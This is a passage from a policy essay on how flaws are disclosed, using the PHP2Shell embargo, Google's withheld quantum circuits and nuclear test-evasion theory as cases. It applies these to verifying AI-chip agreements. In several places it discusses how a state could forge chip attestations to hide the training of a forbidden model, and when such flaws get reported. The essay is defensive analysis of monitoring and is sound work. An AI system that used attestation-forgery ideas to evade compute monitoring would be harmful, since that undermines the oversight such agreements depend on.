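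The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Dozens of security experts objected to a draft of the law in 2023, warning that governments would hold a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or misuse. The final text lets the national team delay passing a report to other countries on security grounds.

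The United States has no general rule like China's, but its intelligence agencies can keep the flaws they discover secret. Officials from several departments weigh the benefit to spying against the risk to the public in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

Suppose the United States and China rely on the same chip to verify an AI agreement, and a university team in Shanghai discovers how to forge the chip's attestations. Chinese rules would let the team report the flaw to the chip's manufacturer, even an American one, but not to an international verifier. If the manufacturer were Chinese, it would have to inform its government within two days. China would then know about a weakness in the checks on its own data centres while the United States still trusted those checks. A team in California could warn the verifier, or it could tell only the US government, which might keep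 the flaw for its own use.

The parties could reduce this danger by exempting verification equipment from their national reporting rules and requiring that every report go to all parties at the same time. A state that wanted to cheat would also learn of the flaw, but the other parties would no longer trust the broken check and could demand inspections before the cheating had gone far.

The European reporting duty would seldom help a verifier, because it applies only once a manufacturer knows that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A forged attestation leaves no victim to complain, and vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A manufacturer could therefore know for years that its attestations were forgeable without being required to report it.

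### Attacks and repairs after publication

Early studies used decoy computers and antivirus records to find out when attacks happen. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on decoys. Public flaws that had a fix attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a fix. When a vendor fixed a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then slowly declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, so a fix also discloses something about the flaw.

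Publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long vendors took to fix flaws before and after the public knew of them. Disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This is good evidence that disclosure forces repairs, but only where a repair is possible. Intel, for example, could not have fixed TEE.fail with an update, regardless of publicity.

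Some attackers exploit software flaws before they are disclosed. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running antivirus software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as such. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

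Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this result. Secrecy protected nobody from the first attackers, who had about ten months to exploit the flaws before publication, but publication attracted far more attackers. The study covers only flaws that attackers exploited and antivirus companies eventually noticed, so it cannot show how often a secret flaw stays unexploited.

The 2012 figures also fit TEE.fail, whose publication probably helped smugglers more than capable states. Those states are the most likely to have found a flaw before it became public, while smugglers resemble the many attackers who start exploiting a flaw after publication.

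In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws reported through channels that told vendors and defenders first (limited disclosure). After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Limited disclosure mostly delayed attacks, which helps a company that can install a fix. If a chip flaw has no fix, the delay helps only if the verifier uses it, for example to send inspectors or install outside sensors.

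Defenders now have much less time than when researchers gathered these data. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, counted 884 flaws that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of these on or before the day the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue. The catalogue gained more than 48,000 entries that year, so attackers are known to exploit only a small percentage of flaws. These counts include only detected attacks, so they are a poor guide to a forgery that its target cannot see.

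AI has lowered the cost of turning a published flaw into a working attack. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a system of AI agents that reproduced 428 of 841 published flaws, at an average cost of less than three dollars each, using public information that included fixes. Withholding the attack method therefore protects less than it used to once a fix is public. The agents worked in test environments, so the result does not show that they could break into a defended company.

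In July 2026 attackers began mass exploitation of a software flaw less than two days after the fix was released. ELLIO, a security company, reports in *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* that its network of decoys recorded the first probe on the morning of 18 July and thousands of attempts by midnight. Over four days the decoys recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses. According to ELLIO, attackers had worked out the flaw from the fix within hours. This case was unusually fast, but it explains why defenders expected the worst three months later.

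### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first warning came in 2024, when a developer noticed signs of one flaw while repairing a problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or enabling new attacks. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action, but the foundation's account says the team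 kept trying and failed to agree. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and said the team was moving towards majority decisions.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP with AI tools, reported an attack with the same underlying cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation made the repair its top priority, and the developers finished it in ten weeks. Private reports achieved what advocates of publication usually expect from public pressure, because they proved that the danger was real, which nobody had done in 2024.

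The secret became harder to keep as more companies learned it. Large web hosts and software distributors received the fix in advance so that they could protect their customers on the day of release. The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned date, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies continued to spread after the firm deleted it. The foundation then made the release a day earlier than planned. It said it could not have acted sooner because the fix was still being packaged.

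Early on 21 October the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, published it before the foundation did. Attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replied the next day in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that the reports did not hold up and that the company should not have published early.

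Amazon reported on the same day that it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws since 17 October, before any of the leaks, so Lorenc's worry was more reasonable than it first looked. But if attacks had begun, every PHP user was in danger, and Chainguard's decision protected its own customers while making other users easier to attack.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. On 26 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaws to its list of those under attack and gave federal agencies three days to install the fixes. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might stay unpatched. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old for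 the developers to support.

The mass attacks that defenders feared did not follow. By 28 October the monitoring company GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Only two had succeeded, both against the company's own deliberately vulnerable decoys. Most of the attack programs circulating in public worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report.

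A few skilled attackers did much better. The security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls and suspected a Chinese group (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fixes came out. The attackers focused on two machines that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated environment. Dream concluded that they had probably developed their attack independently and adapted it to that type of firewall. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another intrusion at a European government body, in which the attackers accessed login secrets and showed signs of using AI agents.

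In *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), the security journalist Zack Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked. He thinks the embargo probably prevented many break-ins, but that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The July case supports the explanation that they were lucky, since attackers then needed only hours to make use of a fix.

Withholding the method may also have helped. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working attacks and had not released them, while the public versions did not seem to work. Sanabria also mentioned research suggesting that public attack programs do not reliably show what criminals have. In the firewall campaign, for example, the attackers did not depend on anything published.

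The emergency fix released in October was incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that PHP's developers released repairs for seven more critical flaws in November, one of which corrected the October fix. By December the trade press was debating whether defenders had overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The small number of known break-ins does not settle the debate, because the alarm led owners to patch their servers or disconnect them, and nobody can know how many servers would otherwise have been broken into.

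For AI compute, the successful attacks matter more than the failed ones. A verifier facing a government should expect an opponent like the one in the firewall campaign, able to build its own attack within days of learning that a flaw exists. Leaving the method out of a public report would delay such an opponent only briefly. It would delay smugglers longer, because most of them probably resemble the many attackers who tried PHP2Shell and failed.

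### How long a secret can last

The risk of an embargo is that someone else will find the flaw before defenders are ready. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often flaws are rediscovered. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 attack programs for flaws unknown to the vendors. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that an attack program stayed usable for nearly seven years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris analysed more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android operating system and a common encryption library. They estimated that a second party finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

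The studies counted different things. RAND's researchers compared a secret collection of flaws with public announcements, so they could not see when a second government had found the same flaw and kept quiet. Their 5.7% is probably too low because it leaves out these cases, which are the most dangerous kind of rediscovery for a verifier. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which several people reported the same flaw in popular products, and companies often pay for such reports. Fewer people examine the inside of an AI chip, so 20% could be too high for an obscure hardware flaw.

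If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *r*, the chance that someone rediscovers a secret flaw within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ. The first two rows of the table use the 2017 estimates, and the third assumes that AI tools have doubled the higher estimate.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Secret fails within three months | Secret fails within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.5% | 25% |
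| 20% | 5% | 67% |
| 40% | 12% | 92% |

A Project Zero embargo lasts about three months. Even at the highest rediscovery rate, the flaw will probably stay secret until the vendor has a fix, after which secrecy is no longer necessary. A chip's working life is closer to five years. If no update can repair the chip, the danger lasts until owners retire it, so a finder who stays silent to protect the regime has to hope that nobody else finds the flaw before then. At a yearly rate of 20%, the chance that someone else has found it passes 50% during the fourth year.

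Discoveries tend to come in clusters, not at the steady rate the formula assumes. The PHP2Shell flaws had been in the code for more than a decade when Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. At a steady 20% a year, the chance of a second discovery on any given day is about one in 1,600. The coincidence is easier to understand when researchers use similar AI tools on the same software, and Calif was working in a programme that OpenAI ran. TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM also appeared within weeks of one another. A finder who has just succeeded with a new tool should therefore assume that others will soon find the same flaw, whatever the long-run average.

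A secret can also leak. Suppose 50 people know about a flaw, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, which is as large as the higher estimate for rediscovery. The PHP embargo covered far more than 50 people and began to fail after ten weeks.

The formula also does not distinguish between the people who might find the flaw. A second university team would probably report it, while an evader would exploit it. The evader also has more reason to search than most researchers, so published averages probably understate the chance that an evader will find the flaw.

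Telling more people about a flaw makes a leak more likely. This is a problem for verification because a warning about a chip flaw that can't be patched would have to reach the vendor, the verifier, every party to the agreement and the specialists each of them relies on. That many people would be unlikely to keep the secret for five years. The finder could instead announce that the flaw exists and withhold the method, as Google did in 2026 with its quantum circuits.

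## Google's withheld quantum circuits, 2026

On 31 March 2026 Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrency wallets, websites and software updates, using far fewer computing resources. It published the resources the attack would need and a cryptographic proof that the method existed, but withheld the method. The method stayed secret for about two months, and the researcher who found it now favours open publication.

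### What Google published and what it withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve it. Such a machine calculates with qubits, which make so many errors that it would need many physical qubits for each reliable one. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), physicists first thought running Shor's method would take billions of qubits. Existing machines typically have hundreds.

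Google's team designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run them in minutes. Earlier estimates were for nearly 20 times as many qubits.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he found the improvement about a year before his June post. He meant to publish it in full, as he had with similar work, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it unlikely that a code-breaking quantum computer would exist within years, but put the chance above 10%. If one arrived that soon, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. The team compromised by publishing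 the circuits' resource requirements and a proof.

Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders needed the new estimate, because people who think an attack is far off will delay preparing for it. They compare withholding the circuits to the long embargoes that security researchers allow for hardware flaws and other problems that are hard to fix. They also worry about false alarms. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if the claim is false. The team therefore wanted to give people a way to check its claim.

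Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing and urge other teams to use the same approach. They do not say what officials asked for or whether officials saw the circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the white paper, later called the episode "academic censorship with ZK" (zero knowledge), according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. Gidney does not identify who pushed back, so it is unclear whether the government wanted the secrecy or only heard about it.

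### Proving that a secret circuit exists

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else about it. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or not as he chooses, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

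Google's proof used a public program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts the circuit's qubits and operations. The team ran the program on its secret circuits and used other software to produce a short proof that they had passed. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuits. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10³⁹. The attack tolerates a few errors, so a circuit that works on 99% of inputs is good enough.

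The proof covers only the step of the attack that needs the most resources. The resources needed for the rest can be worked out with standard methods that were already published. But the figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which this kind of proof cannot confirm.

Some specialists were unsure how much to believe. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a post on a NIST discussion forum, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. Simon usually doubted claims when details were withheld, but noted that the paper had "some very well reputed names on it". Marin Ivezic, a quantum-security consultant, replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim.

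### A forged proof

Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits soon found bugs in Google's testing program that let it accept invalid circuits and undercount the resources they needed. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a forged proof of a circuit that was supposedly better than Google's on every measure and used none of the operations that are hardest for a quantum computer. Google's original software accepted the forgery, and nobody could have told it from a proof of a real advance. Google had fixed the program by the time Trail of Bits published, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims.

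For about two weeks, the proof had been weaker evidence than it appeared. Anyone who believed it was relying on the team's honesty and skill, as Simon had partly admitted. That trust turned out to be justified, but rival states could not rely on such trust. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a library for a different proof system. The flaw, since fixed, also let a dishonest user forge a result.

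Google kept its circuits secret but published its testing program with thorough instructions, an approach that follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Ryan credits the discovery of the bugs entirely to the decision to publish. It allowed an outsider to find the bugs before anyone used them to spread a false alarm. A critic on a cryptography mailing list complained in *Two physics experiment questions* that Google had avoided saying what it had done, so "no-one can challenge it", but Trail of Bits had already challenged the testing program.

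### Two months to a matching circuit

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published at the start of June, describes circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, also released his code, following the field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible.

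The higher of the 2017 estimates of rediscovery implies about a 4% chance of this happening within two months. But Google's researchers had made it much more likely by publishing a technique in October 2025 for a different quantum algorithm that uses some of the same arithmetic. Schrottenloher applied that technique to elliptic curves. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could work out the circuits from its earlier papers, and did not expect them to stay secret through the year. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how long a method would stay secret if nobody had published its main ingredients.

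Others soon improved on both sets of circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the resources needed for the same step. By late July, the best entry's number of qubits multiplied by its number of resource-intensive operations was less than half of Google's figure. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted for the full attack also needed fewer qubits and fewer operations than Google had reported. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examined a circuit with about a quarter fewer qubits than the Google design that used the fewest.

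These later results show how fast a published attack can improve when a computer can score each attempt. They do not show how quickly outsiders would have found the circuits unaided, since the contestants built on Schrottenloher's work. AI is well suited to work that a computer can score. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models improved the best known circuits for seven of eight tasks. For the eighth, the models found a new design for a calculation used in attacks on elliptic curves.

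Google's call for other teams to withhold their circuits had little effect. Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, also co-wrote the paper on the contest, which released everything. The quantum-computing company IonQ has published what it calls the first complete blueprint for breaking elliptic-curve signatures.

### Gidney's objections and the case for delay

Gidney now argues that announcing a solution while keeping it secret draws people to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on such a problem by a hundred. The contest began as a direct result of Google's paper.

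He adds that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Schrottenloher likewise knew what resource requirements were achievable before he published. Aaronson had predicted in April, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, that other groups might soon find the circuits for this reason. A reader of the post recalled that researchers announced an attack on conventional cryptography in 2017 without giving details, and that someone else reconstructed it within a week.

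Publishing a proof also shows who holds the secret, and criminals or governments could then threaten them into revealing it. Gidney writes that once code-breaking quantum computers exist, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that only you know how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources.

The points about attention and rediscovery support silence as much as full publication, because if announcing a result leads others to the method, a researcher could protect the method by announcing nothing. Gidney rejects silence because defenders need to know what resources an attack would need. Aaronson was initially more sympathetic to secrecy. He thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. Security researchers told him that decades of experience in their field favoured publishing. The comparison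 also fits Google badly, because Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret, while Google published its estimate.

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. Two months would be plenty for an ordinary software update, but replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years. Google aims to finish by 2029 and the US government by 2035, although Long and colleagues cite federal guidance from June 2026 that sets a 2031 target for digital signatures in sensitive systems. The secrecy protected almost nobody in the meantime, because no attacker had a machine that could run the circuits. In the forum discussion Simon started, Jeffrey Burdges pointed out that a well-resourced attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. Anyone who could afford to build the quantum computer could presumably afford this too.

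The better defence of Google's approach is that it gave defenders the estimate immediately. A company deciding when to change its cryptography needs to know how large a machine would threaten it, and the circuits would add little to that decision. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved in Two Months* that security teams could use the numbers with confidence only after Schrottenloher's work. He had viewed the proof more favourably in April, before Trail of Bits forged one. Still, Schrottenloher's circuits confirmed Google's figures, so anyone who acted on those figures in March had good information. Bischoff says in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy "backfired", which is too harsh. The secrecy failed to protect the method and attracted competitors, but it did not mislead defenders or give an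 attacker anything usable.

### Believing a claim about a broken chip

A verifier of AI chips would also need a way to check claims about secret methods, because some would be false. Suppose an attestation shows that a state has trained a forbidden model. The state could reply that it knows of a flaw that makes such attestations worthless, but refuse to describe it for security reasons. The verifier could lose a working check by accepting this claim without evidence, or keep trusting a broken one by dismissing every such claim.

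Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because an ordinary computer can test its circuits. The same approach could work for some software flaws, and Babbush and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tried it on vulnerabilities that were already public. It would not work directly for a physical attack on a chip, because a program cannot rerun the attack. But someone who can forge attestations could prove it more simply by having the verifier invent a fingerprint for a program that does not exist and ask for an attestation that a genuine chip is running it. A valid attestation would show that forgery is possible without revealing how it is done.

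That demonstration would not reveal what the attack costs, what access it requires or which other chips are vulnerable, all of which the verifier needs to know. The forger might have obtained a key from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, in which case the chip itself could be sound. A laboratory that all the parties trust would need to examine the method privately. Any software used in the test should be public, so that outsiders can look for bugs like those in Google's program.

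Withholding the method would probably be more useful for a chip flaw than it was for Google, because an evader could exploit a chip flaw immediately, whereas nobody can yet run the quantum circuits. Smugglers would also find it harder to reproduce a hidden method, since they have fewer resources than an organisation able to build a quantum computer. The secret might last longer too. Quantum researchers publish most of their techniques and can test new circuits on ordinary computers, while a physical attack takes laboratory work on hardware whose makers disclose little about its design. But the cluster of discoveries in 2025 suggests that a verifier should not count on the secret lasting for years.

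Gidney's warning about identifying the holder of a secret also matters more for AI chips. A university team that proved it could forge attestations would become a target for governments that wanted to evade the agreement, and few universities could protect their researchers and computers from an intelligence agency. The team could ask the verifier to announce the flaw without naming who found it. It would also need to choose carefully which officials to consult. If American researchers spoke only to the US government before announcing a flaw, as Google apparently did, China might suspect that Washington had obtained the method, and a zero-knowledge proof could not rule this out.

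## Nuclear test monitoring: published evasion theory and the Indian tests of 1998

In 1959 American physicists published a theory of how a state could hide an underground nuclear test. The theory gave opponents of a test ban a lasting argument, but it also helped to prompt research that greatly improved monitoring. In 1995 an American ambassador reportedly showed an Indian official a satellite photograph of India's test site. This may have helped to delay an Indian test, but it also taught India something about what American satellites could see. When India tested in May 1998, the United States was surprised more because of its own assumptions and unexamined photographs than because of that disclosure.

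### Latter's theory

Underground explosions send waves through the Earth that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. Earthquakes do the same many times a day, so a monitor has to detect a signal, locate its source and decide whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the scientists had data from only one underground nuclear test.

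Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist who opposed a test ban, complained that the plan ignored deliberate evasion. In a contest with the police, he wrote, the bootlegger "has a great advantage". At Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied methods of evasion. They calculated that an explosion inside a large enough underground cavity would send out much weaker waves than an ordinary underground test, an effect specialists call decoupling. Albert Latter, one of the theory's main developers, also opposed a ban. RAND's report, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, was dated 30 March 1959, and a congressional committee reprinted it the following year (Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, 1998).

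Latter and Hans Bethe formally presented the theory to Soviet and British scientists in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe, a physicist, supported a test ban and had chaired a panel that thought a ban would benefit the United States. The two men wanted opposite outcomes from the negotiations, so their agreement was good evidence that the physics was right.

Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. Barth writes that they rejected the theory as speculation, but according to Richards and Zavales, they conceded after several meetings that it was valid in principle and said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

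Whether the method would work in practice mattered more than the theory. A physicist who had advised the White House on test monitoring later called the theory "undeniably correct" in Forum on Physics & Society, but added that an evader would also have to build the cavity without anyone noticing and make sure it held. In 1959 the scientists in Geneva could not settle whether this was feasible, and they could not suggest a way to defeat the method.

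### Trials and money for seismology

The first American trials, in March 1960, used chemical explosives. They supported the theory in general, but the effect was weaker than Latter had calculated. A government panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner had predicted this a year earlier.

A larger project, Dribble, was supposed to compare muffled and ordinary explosions. Its planners expected the first cavity to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 the government had spent more than that without starting to build it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that such a test would be hard to carry out at all, let alone in secret. They conclude that the method's practical value "appears to be much more limited than envisioned in 1963". The trials corrected the most alarming interpretation of the theory, but by then the negotiations it had affected were over.

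Berkner's panel also recommended a large research programme. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel proposed $18 million a year, roughly 25 times as much, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Congress provided the money for seismology, and the Defense Department ran the work as part of Project Vela. According to the American Institute of Physics, the seismic part, Vela Uniform, aimed to improve American detection of underground tests.

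The project paid for about 125 standard recording stations, most of them outside the United States. Their earthquake records also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics. The most useful discovery for monitoring was that an explosion produces much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the interior. Seismologists could tell most explosions from earthquakes by comparing the two kinds of wave. By the late 1960s they could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network. The Seismological Society of America credits the programme with developing the technical basis for all later American test-ban negotiations.

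Publication of the theory was only partly responsible for this. The White House had set up Berkner's panel in response to Latter's preliminary findings and to new test data that made monitoring look harder. The panel reported on 16 March 1959, two weeks before the date on RAND's report, so telling officials privately had been enough to produce the recommendation. Publication may have helped persuade Congress to fund it.

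### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspections, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, that by early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

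Muffling explains little of that gap. Inspectors need a suspicious signal to investigate, so the two sides were arguing mainly about signals that their stations would record but could not identify. Most of these signals would come from earthquakes, and the uncertainty about them had causes other than muffling.

At the 1959 meetings, American and Soviet scientists fitted different lines to the same test data. For a small explosion, the Soviet line gave a seismic magnitude about half a point higher than the American one. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common with each point down the scale, so half a point changes the number of earthquakes of similar magnitude by a factor of more than three. The Americans estimated that there were 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide, while the Soviets first estimated 7,400 and then 3,000.

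The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a modest-sized nuclear explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero.

The US government also became more willing to accept a full ban after the theory was public, so the theory had evidently not convinced Kennedy that a ban was hopeless. The government had proposed in 1960 to leave smaller underground tests out of the treaty, but it dropped that exemption in 1962. It also asked for fewer inspections, partly because Vela's research had found fewer Soviet earthquakes than expected.

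It was more influential in Congress. Time reported that in 1960 the country's leading detection experts told two subcommittees that the ability to conceal small explosions was fast overtaking the ability to detect them. Romney raised muffling again at hearings in March 1963. Kennedy needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales think he could not have won it for a full ban even if Khrushchev had accepted the number of inspections the Americans wanted.

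Other opponents had objections that did not depend on the theory. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. The American military chiefs supported even the limited treaty only if the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. The published theory made a full ban harder to ratify, but the dispute over inspections and the military's wish to keep testing would probably have kept underground tests out of the treaty anyway.

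The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not cover underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Those countries had no full ban to evade, so the evasion theory did harm through its effect on politics, not by helping anyone cheat.

Technical doubts remained politically useful long afterwards. Between 1982 and 1990 the superpowers renegotiated the checks for two agreements that limited underground explosions. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that these talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. Daley describes muffling as "real, not invented", but notes that opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to an evader and treat any remaining possibility of evasion as grounds for rejecting the ban.

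Keeping the theory secret would not have prevented this. Teller and Latter had access to officials and would have made the same case in private, where fewer scientists could have challenged it. The 1959 debate lacked a reliable estimate, published alongside the theory, of how difficult the method would be.

### What the National Academies published

Negotiators completed a ban on all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, then reviewed the technical objections twice.

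The panel for the first review, in 2002, was told to take decoupling into account. The review's open summary mentioned a classified annex with additional detail and analysis (Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*), but the main conclusions were public. The panel found that verification was "better than generally supposed" (Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty*, 2002) and that states with little testing experience were much less likely than Russia or China to succeed in hiding a significant test.

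This kind of conclusion was missing in 1959. Senators deciding how to vote needed to know which countries could plausibly cheat and how much they would gain, and the panel could tell them without explaining how to cheat.

The second review, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), has two full versions, one classified and one open. According to the preface, their findings and recommendations are identical, except for a few places where the open version paraphrases a classified passage. The committee had seen secret intelligence assessments, including a 2010 estimate on the treaty. The open version still includes an appendix called "Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing", so the existence of evasion methods was not secret.

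Readers have to trust the committee that the two versions match. The choice of people gives some reason for that trust. Richards and Van der Vink, who had both criticised exaggerated doubts about monitoring, served on the seismology subcommittee. The outside reviewers included staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, though reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions. Government agencies also spent about a year checking the report for secrets before releasing it.

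Publishing what monitors can do may also deter states from testing, because a state that does not know how good the monitoring is may underestimate the risk of detection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) highlights the committee's finding that any potential tester would have to worry about being detected.

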